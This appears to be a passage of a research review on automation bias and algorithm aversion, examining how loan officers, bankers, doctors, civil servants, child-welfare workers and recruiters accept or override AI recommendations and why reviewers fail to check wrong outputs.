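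The gain averaged only 0.2% of the money lent, and the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. Differences in loan size accounted for most of the difference in profit. The officers' credit lines were on average 27% larger than the AI's, so the officers' extra profit seems to have come largely from lending more rather than from earning more on each yuan.

Chen and colleagues then looked for circumstances in which officers added more or less profit than usual. They found many of these in the officers' written notes, which explain the reasons for each decision. The effects below are converted into yuan for every CNY 100,000 lent, and compare loans in each circumstance with other loans:

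| Circumstance | Difference in officers' contribution (CNY) |
|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +460 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | +370 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +220 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +220 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1,470 |
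| Officer and borrower come from the same hometown | −1,000 |
| Officer lags behind colleagues in approvals | −700 |
| Employee who took the application works in a remote area | −600 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −480 |
| Decision fell close to a public holiday | −380 |
| Decision fell in the busiest hours of the day | −230 |

### Information that the model lacks

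The positive effects all involve soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete. Like the severance payment in the German interviews, such facts can change what the figures in a form or database mean. But even family support, the most useful kind of information, added value worth less than half of one per cent of the amount lent.

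A randomised experiment with trade credit suggests that there may be little room for such contributions. Suppliers give trade credit when they let business customers pay later, so they must judge credit risk much as a bank does. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) covered 428 suppliers and almost 500,000 of their customers. All the suppliers used a platform that scored customers with a neural network and recommended a credit line for each.

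Half of the suppliers received a slider, initially set at the recommended credit line, which they could move to reflect their expertise and private information. The control group saw only the recommendation. Departures from the recommended lines increased by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than in the control group. Their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores also improved more.

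The reduction in credit risk came entirely from the most opaque customers, private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For listed companies, and for private firms that used social media, the suppliers' discretion had no measurable effect. Costello and colleagues infer that models now capture some information that lenders once had to gather in person. Their evidence is from 2019, and models have since gained access to more kinds of data. Still, the Chinese results suggest that talking to the borrower can help.

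The suppliers may have relied too heavily on the score before the experiment. They already decided how much credit to give and used the score as one input, yet they departed from it further once they were given a slider for doing so. They may have been following some recommendations for opaque customers that their own knowledge should have led them to change. Costello and colleagues assume instead that the suppliers had previously faced constraints on departing from the model. If so, the slider removed an obstacle, and the suppliers had not been too trusting. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

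Staff may also improve on a score by using the same data differently. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) examined loans made between 2007 and 2020 by LendingClub, a large American platform that matched borrowers with investors. After its algorithm had priced their loans, the platform randomly selected some borrowers for staff to verify. Woo and colleagues compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, so the main difference between them was whether a person had reviewed the loan.

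Human review led to higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict who would default even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction. A higher rate also makes a loan harder to repay, so the increases themselves might have caused the defaults. To test this, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 funding shock at the platform as an outside source of variation in rates, and concluded that the reviewers had mostly detected risk rather than created it.

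Woo and colleagues attribute the reviewers' advantage to processing the same information differently. But verification might also have given reviewers new information, such as an income that did not match the borrower's documents, and the advantage would then have come from that. Woo and colleagues add that reviewers may have raised some rates out of caution or distrust of the algorithm. Reviewers can therefore improve the ranking of borrowers and still charge too much overall. A reviewer who accepted the algorithm's price would have produced neither the better ranking nor the overcharging.

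### Incentives can look like distrust

Some of the worst overrides in the Chinese data probably had little to do with what officers thought of the AI. Among the circumstances linked to incentives, officers' contribution to profit fell most sharply when they came from the same hometown as the borrower. It also fell when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, whose progress the company displayed on a large screen in the meeting room. An officer in either position has a motive to approve a weak loan even if the AI's warning is convincing.

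Trade creditors faced a similar temptation. Suppliers given the slider took on worse credit risks among customers whom other suppliers also wanted, but their later sales orders grew more than those of the control group. Judged by credit risk alone, they overrode good recommendations, but a sales manager might consider the extra risk worth taking. Costello and colleagues point out that developers usually train models to predict a single outcome, whereas lenders may have several goals.

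*A tale of two intelligences*, an article in the credit union trade publication CUInsight, describes a randomised experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams that covered 2 million car loan applications in 40 states. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, machine underwriters outperformed human ones, who underpriced loans to win business and were worse at processing hard information, such as income and spending data, in complex cases. The experiment compared people with machines, so it does not show whether staff would notice a machine's mistakes when reviewing its recommendations.

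To change its officers' incentives, the Chinese lender began in July 2024 to evaluate them with equal weight on the number of loans they approved and the default rate. Before then, it had no formal evaluation policy, and loan quality did not explicitly count. After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains in profit. Hometown ties and remote locations did less damage, but pressure from lagging behind colleagues did more.

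The two circumstances that Chen and colleagues treat as signs of algorithm aversion also became more costly in the second half of the year. They interpret this as officers relying less on the AI once their pay depended more on being right. If they are right, making staff more accountable for bad loans may increase overrides without improving them. But the lender introduced the pay policy for everyone at once, so other changes during 2024 could also explain the difference. For example, it separated its loan approval and sales departments at about the same time.

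### Distrust or diligence?

The evidence for aversion at the Chinese lender is weaker than the evidence about incentives, because nobody measured what the officers thought of the AI. Some clearly had doubts, and one told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But Chen and colleagues had to infer aversion from two features of the loans for their statistical analysis.

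The first feature was that the borrower also had loans from other lenders. Earlier research suggests that AI has an advantage in complex cases like these, and the officers' screen marked them with a special tag, so officers who still made large changes may have trusted the AI too little. But this feature describes the borrower, so it doesn't show what the officer thought of the AI. Officers might fully accept that the AI was better at complex cases and still make mistakes when they tried to account for a borrower's other debts.

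The second was that the officer asked to see documents, such as a business permit or financial statements, that the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues count this as a sign of distrust. In a study of complacency, the same request could count as proper checking, since a reviewer can't catch an error in the AI's reading of a document without looking at the document. Officers may have asked for documents mainly when something seemed wrong, so these loans may have been harder cases from the start. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included all the other circumstances.

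The results for fatigue are just as hard to classify. Officers contributed less to profit in the busiest hours and around holidays. They might have made careless changes, or they might have followed the AI when they would normally have improved on it. Only the second would be over-reliance, and a fall in average profit is consistent with both.

A more basic problem with the profit comparison is that nobody observed what would have happened on the AI's terms. In a discussion of the paper, also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu (2026) objects most strongly to the assumption that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under either decision. Suppose the AI recommends CNY 100,000 for one year, the officer grants CNY 200,000 for two years, and the borrower defaults under the larger debt. The calculation assumes that the borrower would also have defaulted on the smaller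 loan, although they might have repaid it. The study would then understate the harm done by the officer's larger loan.

Chen and colleagues report similar results when they look only at loans that were unlikely to default. That check makes the findings more credible for ordinary loans but leaves out the cases where Liu's objection matters most. The lender also lost very little principal to default. It could pursue debtors forcefully, including by pressuring their relatives and business contacts, and China has no personal bankruptcy. In a country with stronger protection for debtors, the same generous overrides might have cost far more.

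Liu also points out that the data exclude applications that officers rejected, because privacy rules prevented the company from keeping them. The company says that officers rarely turned down an application the AI had approved. If that is true, the gap is small, but it still affects the findings about soft information. Officers who heard something discouraging from a borrower could have refused the loan, and their notes would then be missing from the sample. The remaining notes mostly record good news that supported an approval.

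### How large is over-trust in credit?

These results rule out wholesale deference, at least in the settings that researchers have studied. If staff had simply done what the system suggested, each study would have looked quite different:

| Study | Expected result if staff always followed the system | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues, bankers with the discriminatory AI | Chosen borrowers repay 119.8 points | They repaid 109.8 |
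| Wang and colleagues | Joint decisions equal the algorithm's | Joint decisions were better |
| Chen and colleagues | Officers approve no loans that the AI would reject | Such loans made up about 61% of the sample |
| Costello and colleagues | A slider changes nothing | Departures from recommended credit lines increased |
| Woo and colleagues | Human review leaves interest rates unchanged | Rates rose |

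Staff who often ignore an AI can still accept many of its wrong outputs. In the European experiment, participants sided with the AI's strongest recommendations about 55% of the time. If they could not tell its good advice from its bad advice, they would have followed about 55% of the wrong recommendations, a high rate of over-reliance, and rejected about 45% of the right ones. The bankers' results are consistent with this, because having an AI did not lead them to choose better borrowers.

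The same people can therefore show both algorithm aversion and over-reliance. Telling the European bankers to trust the AI less would have led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but also to reject more correct ones, which they were already rejecting too often. The microloan evaluators did better when they had a reason to doubt a particular output.

There is no reliable estimate yet of over-trust in everyday lending, and the existing studies may understate it. The Chinese officers had clear authority to override the AI, half an hour with each borrower and a duty to explain their decisions in writing. Their employer had brought in experienced lenders for their judgement. They also disagreed with the AI so often that they had little chance to become complacent. A front-desk adviser who sees hundreds of sound AI approvals and has a queue of customers waiting works under very different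 conditions.

The studies also deal almost exclusively with commission errors. Every reviewer had a recommendation, a score or a price to accept or change, so none of the experiments tested whether staff would spot a forged payslip that the software had failed to flag. Credit research has little evidence on unflagged errors of this kind. When staff can see a recommendation and are free to reject it, the evidence suggests that credit professionals rarely defer to it outright and that poorly chosen overrides are at least as serious a problem.

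## How strong is the bias in other financial work and other professions?

Outside credit, the strength of the bias varies widely by task. In some medical experiments, wrong advice from a computer cut doctors' accuracy by half or more. In a series of Dutch experiments, by contrast, about nine in ten participants declined to follow a low score that conflicted with a written evaluation. There is less direct evidence on financial staff. In the most useful study, which covers investment advice, bankers often disagreed with an AI and lost little by doing so.

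### Bankers advising on investments

In 2021 one of Germany's largest savings banks was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage field experiment on the advice those customers would receive.

The researchers trained a neural network on just over a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform. It predicted default from seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income, the interest rate and the purpose of the loan, and its predictions were correct for about 73% of loans outside its training data. The system converted each prediction into one of seven risk grades. It also recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

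Twenty-seven experienced bankers then judged ten loans each, drawn from a set of 24. For each loan, they gave a risk grade and a recommendation, saw the AI's risk grade, and gave both again. Two of each banker's recommendations were picked at random, one from before they saw the AI's grade and one from after, and they earned €10 for each that was correct.

The bankers moved towards the AI's grades, but their final grades still differed from the AI's by almost one level on average. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of the 270 cases. The researchers had hidden the AI's recommendation to stop bankers from simply accepting it, so the other 30% were not quite overrides. A banker could agree with the AI about the risk and still advise against the loan because the interest seemed too low. Agreement might well have been higher if the bankers had seen the recommendation.

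The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. But with only 27 bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two.

These figures give a rough estimate of how well the bankers chose when to disagree with the AI. They disagreed with it in about 81 cases and ended up about eight correct answers behind, so they were right in roughly 36 of those cases and the AI in 45. If the AI was right on 70% of all the loans, as it was on the ten that the researchers used in the second stage, bankers who disagreed at random would have been right in only about 24 of the 81 cases.

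On that assumption, the bankers could tell good outputs from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to improve on the AI. They would have agreed with about 45 of its 81 wrong recommendations (55%) and disagreed with about 45 of its 189 right ones (24%). Some of the 45 shared errors were probably mistakes the bankers would have made without the AI.

### Customers and the banker's endorsement

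In the second stage, the researchers showed ten of the loans to customers visiting two of the bank's branches, and analysed the answers of 130 people. Each customer had €100 to invest in each loan, decided alone, then saw advice and decided again. At least one customer in ten would win the actual outcome of one of their decisions.

The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the AI, from a banker who had worked with the AI, or from someone described only as a banker. The last two groups saw the same advice, the answer bankers had given most often in the first stage.

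On the four loans where all three groups saw the same advice, customers followed it 79% of the time if a banker had worked with the AI and 68% of the time if it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers. It was about 21 points for the riskier loans, but the gap for the safer ones could have been due to chance. Customers were about as willing to follow advice labelled as the banker's own as advice from a banker working with the AI, so they were probably responding to the banker's involvement rather than to a belief that bankers and AI work well together.

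The banker's involvement had not made this advice more accurate. The AI's recommendations and the bankers' were each right on seven of the ten loans, though they differed on two. Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which they showed 100 people the same advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. They attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, or how comfortable people feel relying on an adviser.

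The extra trust helped these customers earn more because the advice was usually right. Yang and colleagues warn that the extra trust could harm customers if the AI were unreliable. If a bank's adviser forwards an unsuitable portfolio without checking it, the client may be more likely to accept it than if the software had sent it directly.

*Consumer Finance and AI* (Packin, 2020) reports a survey experiment in which Americans preferred to follow an algorithm's recommendations over a human expert's when making consumer finance decisions, including significant investments. They still did so after the algorithm had performed poorly or made mistakes. Packin calls this "the death of the second opinion", because people who regard the algorithm as the superior expert have little reason to ask anyone else.

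The two findings are compatible because Packin compared algorithms with human experts, whereas the German study compared an AI alone with an AI whose output a banker had reviewed. The German customers had also chosen to visit a branch, so they may have liked dealing with bankers more than most people do.

Packin describes people's comfort with algorithms as automation bias, but preferring an algorithm is not a mistake if it gives better advice. Packin also cites earlier research in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing its imperfect forecasts, even when those forecasts had been more accurate than their own. The survey is a useful record of attitudes before chatbots became common, but it can't show whether a bank's customers would notice a bad recommendation today.

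### Large effects in medicine, and none in some other fields

The widest collection of evidence comes from Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. The studies appeared between 2015 and April 2025, and most often measured the bias by how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. Eleven of them were in healthcare, including two with very large effects:

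| Task and participants | Comparison accuracy | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings, cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Heart tracings, other physicians | 86.4% | 27.4% |
| Mammograms, highly experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |

These studies were small, with 30 physicians and 27 radiologists. The drops in accuracy may also overstate the harm. If the comparison doctors had correct advice, it may have raised their accuracy, and part of the drop would come from losing that help. Even so, the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the cases right when the AI was wrong.

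Another study tested 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians on chest X-rays. The radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it anyway. As in the European Commission's experiment, people's stated views of the AI poorly predicted their behavior.

Some studies found that professionals did not defer to AI. Romeo and Conti cite a study of 223 dermatologists as an example of under-reliance. Three other studies, including one of 124 police officers and one on mental health diagnosis, found no automation bias. In these studies, people tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought. Romeo and Conti object that such studies overlook people who express reluctance about an AI but follow its wrong advice anyway. This is a fair criticism of research on attitudes, but a weaker one of studies that record what people chose.

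An average across the 35 studies would be a poor estimate of how common the bias is. Romeo and Conti included only experiments that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so researchers had often designed the tasks to produce it. Nearly half of the participants also came from one study, in which 9,000 people classified aeroplanes.

Only three of the studies concerned finance, and none of these tested bank staff. In one, 150 senior executives made decisions about investing in research and development. AI advice improved their decisions but also led them to overestimate how reliable the AI was. In another, 40 university students evaluated loans. The third used a trust game, in which 319 people decided whether to cooperate with a partner for money. They relied more on advice labelled as an AI's than on advice labelled as an expert's, even when it contradicted what they could see about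 the partner.

### A score that most people rejected

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people give a score more weight because an algorithm produced it. It is the best documented of the three studies that found no automation bias.

Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had, and told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed written evaluation, while one of the other two had a poor one.

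The first two studies covered 1,509 members of the public. Of those who saw an algorithm's scores, 11.1% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 10.5% of those who saw the consultants' scores. The difference could easily be due to chance. About 80% of each group dismissed the teacher with the poor written evaluation instead.

A third study repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, shortly after the government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and the authorities had wrongly accused many families of fraud. In the study, 4.8% of the civil servants followed the algorithm's score, while 8.6% followed the consultants' score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this caution to the scandal, citing the lack of a clear difference among civil servants who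 had not known that public bodies used algorithms.

These results are good evidence that people don't automatically give an algorithm more authority than a human expert, but weaker evidence about how well people catch errors. Nobody knew which teacher would turn out best, so a participant who trusted a score advertised as 95% accurate was not clearly wrong. The conflict between the score and the written evaluation was also hard to miss, because they appeared side by side in a small table. A loan officer may have to open several documents to find a similar conflict.

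The second study also tested selective adherence, by giving the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. The table shows how many of the 792 participants of Dutch descent dismissed that teacher:

| Source of the score | Teacher with a Dutch name | Teacher with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
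| Both groups together | 8.6% | 12.3% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype, whether the score comes from an algorithm or a consultant, because the effect did not differ significantly between the two sources. But nearly all of the effect came from participants who saw the consultants' scores. Even the combined result was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. The study is therefore weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

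The civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0%) than the one with the Dutch name (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, although some may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty risk score

Most experiments use invented errors, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real ones caused by a software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, which workers could drop only with a supervisor's approval.

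The fault fed some wrong data into the tool, so the displayed score sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared what workers did when the displayed score was right, too high or too low. The fault had accidentally seeded real cases with errors.

Call workers investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of these underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers had recognised real need.

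Part of the 57% may reflect sound judgement rather than over-reliance. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so many of the cases marked by mistake were probably still fairly high-risk. Workers may also have investigated for good reasons that the model did not account for. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory mark. We don't know what they would have done with the wrongly marked cases without the mark, so we can't tell how many investigations it caused.

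The tool changed which calls workers investigated. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mark, up from 58%, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. They used the score and still corrected some of its errors, which is close to what a bank would want from its reviewers.

### Which tasks invite deference?

The results of these studies probably differ partly because some outputs are harder to check than others. The Dutch participants could see the contradictory evidence at a glance, whereas a radiologist has to search an image for it. Romeo and Conti find in their review that people defer more when the task is complex, the workload is heavy or time is short. They also cite an earlier review's conclusion that undue trust becomes more likely as outputs become harder to verify. The stakes seem to matter less, since people also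 over-rely on algorithms when choosing products for themselves.

If people defer to AI outputs because checking them takes effort, we should expect them to defer more to long drafts written by a language model than to scores. A loan officer can compare one risk score with one application, but a financial analyst who receives a ten-page summary of a company's accounts may have to check dozens of separate statements, most of them correct. The summary may also leave out an important liability, which the analyst would have to read the accounts to discover.

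The type of question may also affect how much people rely on algorithms. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a machine or a disease in a patient, where a person could in principle find out the truth at the time. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned predictions, such as students' performance or a shop's sales, where even a good forecaster is often wrong. Lenders predict whether someone will repay, which could help to explain why studies of lenders tend to find too little use of algorithms.

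Other financial work is closer to diagnosis. An auditor asks whether an invoice is genuine, and a money-laundering analyst asks whether a payment belongs to a criminal scheme. If the pattern holds in finance, these staff may defer more than loan officers do, and results from loan officers would be a poor guide to their behaviour. But the two lines of research differ in many other ways, including the people and systems studied, so the type of question may not explain the difference in deference.

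People may also find it harder to notice what an AI has missed than to reject its false alarms, as they did in a set of experiments on finding objects in images reported by Romeo and Conti. The child-welfare workers showed the opposite pattern, doing better when the score was too low than when it was too high, possibly because they did not depend on the score to alert them to danger. Every case reached them through a phone call, and the caller might describe the danger directly.

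An analyst who reviews transaction alerts usually has no such caller. The software chooses which transactions the analyst sees, so a suspicious payment that it doesn't flag may never be reviewed. Even if another alert leads the analyst to open a file containing the payment, the object-finding experiments suggest that people would often overlook it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to grow as staff get used to systems that perform well. They point out that pilots and doctors use reliable automation every day, while many of their participants had little experience of algorithms in public bodies. An experiment cited by Yang and colleagues gives this some support. Recruiters with a high-performing AI became less careful and screened CVs worse. The savings bankers judged only ten loans each, so their independence might not last through a year of mostly correct risk grades.

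### From doctors and students to bank staff

The medical results show that trained professionals can follow wrong advice on tasks they would often get right alone, so a bank can't assume that qualified staff are immune. The size of the drops transfers less well. In the study of heart tracings, half of the automated diagnoses in one condition were wrong, and a bank would soon withdraw a system that performed so badly. Lending also differs from reading a scan because it depends on prediction rather than diagnosis.

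Student experiments probably exaggerate the problem for experienced reviewers. Romeo and Conti find that professional experience and knowledge of the field protect people most consistently against wrong advice. For example, in a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with the AI's errors. A student with no knowledge of lending has little basis for questioning a confident prediction, while a loan officer may recognise that an income figure makes no sense for the borrower's occupation.

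Experience seems to reduce some kinds of error more than others. The less experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were more likely to accept an AI score that overstated the risk, but omission errors were similar at all levels of experience. If the same is true in finance, putting senior staff on alert review would reduce wrongful escalations more than missed cases.

Staff hired after a tool is introduced are a separate concern. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the call workers did well partly because they could still consult the county's records, which contained the correct data, and partly because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They ask whether workers hired later would do as well. The same question applies to bank advisers who have never assessed an applicant without a score on the screen.

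## Why do reviewers defer to a wrong output?

Reviewers may accept a wrong output because checking it seems a waste of effort, they overlook the evidence against it, they never hear about earlier errors, or disagreeing could get them into trouble. Experiments support some of these explanations, while others rest on interviews or on reasoning about incentives. People also tend to overrate their own judgement, which pushes them towards rejecting outputs, and the same reviewer can easily accept some outputs too readily and reject others too readily.

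### When a check is worth the effort

Most checks find nothing, because most outputs are right. A reviewer gains from checking an output only if

p × d × V > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, V is what catching it is worth to the reviewer, and c is what the check costs the reviewer in time and effort.

As an illustration, suppose a check reveals half of all errors (d = 0.5), catching an error is worth 100 to the reviewer, and the effort of a check counts as 3 on the same scale. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the expected benefit of a check is 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so checking is worth the effort. If only 2% are wrong, the expected benefit is 1, and the reviewer is better off accepting the output unread. The benefit equals the effort at an error rate of 6%.

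The bank has more at stake than the reviewer. If each caught error saves it 4,000, a check is worth 40 to the bank even when only 2% of outputs are wrong, and checking pays at any error rate above 0.15%. At error rates between 0.15% and 6%, the bank wants checks that the reviewer has no reason to make. A reviewer who skips them is complacent by the bank's standard, but isn't lazy or mistaken about the software.

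This gap means better software can lead to worse decisions. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer checks every output and catches half the errors, so 5% of decisions are wrong. If an update cuts the error rate to 5.5%, the reviewer stops checking and 5.5% of decisions are wrong. The update would have to cut the error rate to below 5% to make up for the lost checks.

Reviewers don't calculate this for each file, and they can only guess at most of the quantities. But the formula helps sort the other causes, because reviewers will check less when errors seem rarer, checks seem less likely to reveal them, or time seems scarcer.

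### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, builds a mathematical model on the same idea. An AI gives each job candidate a signal s between 0 and 1, and a number a describes how precise the AI is. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the odds that a candidate is good are

odds = (s ÷ (1 − s))^(a − 1)

When a is 1, the odds are always even and the signal is worthless. A correct decision is worth 1, and the recruiter can either decide on the signal alone or pay a cost C to find out the truth. The recruiter therefore investigates only when the probability of a good candidate is between C and 1 − C.

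Suppose C is 0.1, so the recruiter investigates any candidate whose probability is between 10% and 90%. With a = 2, a signal of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, so the recruiter investigates and gets the decision right. With a = 3, the same signal gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The recruiter now accepts the candidate without investigating and is wrong about 6% of the time, so the more precise AI has made this decision less accurate.

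The model assumes that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua calls this a simplification and argues that the AI's precision would still substitute for human effort without it. But the assumption also implies that distrusting an AI can only improve decisions, because an extra check never does harm. This fits lending poorly, since the European bankers who kept departing from their AI's grades earned less than they would have by following them.

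To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to decide which of 44 candidates for a software engineering job were good enough at maths to interview, based on their CVs. The CVs came from an international survey that had also tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

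Some recruiters worked without an AI, while others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Dell’Acqua told them how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 CVs with feedback, then judged 32 without it. The results below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For the groups with an AI, they add its estimated effect to the average for recruiters without one:

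| Recruiters' AI | Right decisions | Accuracy score (1 to 10) | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each CV than those with the 85% AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made people less attentive. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent only about a second less than those with no AI, which could be due to chance, and the groups clicked on about the same number of sections in each CV. The gap seems to come mainly from the weaker AI slowing recruiters down.

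The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on the 10-point score (p = 0.06), which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. The weaker AI may therefore have improved recruiters' sense of when they were right more than it improved their decisions. Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit mainly to experienced recruiters, who gained 3.1 points in accuracy from the weaker AI, compared with 0.4 for the less experienced, but that contrast is also well within the margin of error.

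Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate also rejected too much good advice. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. Even recruiters who knew their AI was right in more than 99% of cases got 15% of their decisions wrong. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their effort to the accuracy they expect, but it gives a bank little reason to buy a less accurate model.

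### Attention, first numbers and self-doubt

Reviewers can also fail to check outputs that they meant to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, and explained both with a single model based on attention. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An adviser at a bank branch might be talking to a customer, correcting a form and watching the queue. The software already seems to be taking care of the credit rating, so checking it is the easiest task to neglect.

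Attention can fail even when the reviewer opens the file. In the German severance case, an adviser might leave the pension letter unopened, read it and dismiss it, or look at it without taking in what it means for the red light, which psychologists compare to looking without seeing. A bank that recorded which documents its staff opened would detect only the first of these failures.

Too little trust can also stop reviewers from checking. Slides on the National Academies website describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore or switch off a system they trust too little. An anti-money-laundering analyst could both distrust and over-trust the same software, closing its alerts unread after hundreds of false alarms but assuming that a customer without an alert must be safe.

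A displayed score may also influence reviewers before they have formed a view. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen earlier, even an irrelevant one. A loan officer who moves towards a score isn't necessarily anchoring, because an accurate score deserves some weight. To distinguish anchoring from reasonable reliance, a researcher could show people a number they know is random, or vary whether they see the score before or after the file.

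The closest evidence comes from radiology. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed the economist Alex Moehring about an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. When the radiologists saw its assessment of a chest X-ray, their own moved closer to it, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the assessment made them more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that a patient did not have the disease, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

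Moehring thinks this happened because radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall and also forgot that its output was based on the same X-ray they were reading, so they counted some of the evidence twice. He does not attribute it to anchoring. Loan officers can easily count evidence twice too. Suppose 5% of applicants default, and a low income triples the odds of default. A low-income applicant's risk is then about 14%. If the bank's score is poor only because of that income, it adds no new information. But an officer who treats it as separate evidence and triples the odds again will arrive at 32%.

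A check can also be useless if it relies on the same information as the software. If the software took an applicant's income from a forged payslip, an adviser who compares the rating with that payslip will find they agree. In the checking formula, d is close to zero for this error, and the adviser may trust the rating more than before.

Reviewers also likely defer because they lack confidence in their own skill. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, cites earlier research that found less automation bias among people who were confident in their own decisions. Reviewers who doubt their skill may expect a check to reveal little, or may find an error and assume they have misunderstood something.

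A new adviser who judges borrowers less well than the software should usually follow it. But self-doubt becomes a problem when evidence such as a letter confirming a pension takes no special skill to understand, and the adviser still assumes the software must be right.

PSQH also cites a finding that people are less likely to question automation once it seems right at least 70% of the time. That can't be a general threshold, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters studied CVs more closely with an AI that was 75% accurate than with no AI.

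### Errors that reviewers never hear about

Reviewers can correct their trust in a system only if they learn about its mistakes. Loan outcomes arrive late or not at all, so most of what reviewers learn about those mistakes must come from their own checks.

Checking a few files reveals very little about how often the software is wrong. Suppose an adviser handles 400 applications a month, opens 20 of the files, and spots half of the errors in those 20. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the adviser will find one error every two months on average. If a faulty update doubles the error rate, the adviser will find one a month. Few people would notice that change, even though wrong outputs would rise from 20 a month to 40.

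An adviser who stops checking the software's outputs finds no errors, however many there are. This can feel like proof that the software is reliable, which gives the adviser even less reason to start checking again. The problem is worse when the output is to decline a loan, because a loan that isn't made can't later default and remind the adviser that the software makes mistakes.

Züger and colleagues list how a bank handles system errors as one factor that influences reviewers in German lending. They argue that a system won't improve if the bank fails to identify its wrong decisions, and that this affects how competent the system seems to staff and how willing they are to follow it. Staff may stop trusting a system if they keep seeing the same unrepaired mistake, or trust it too much if they never hear about its mistakes.

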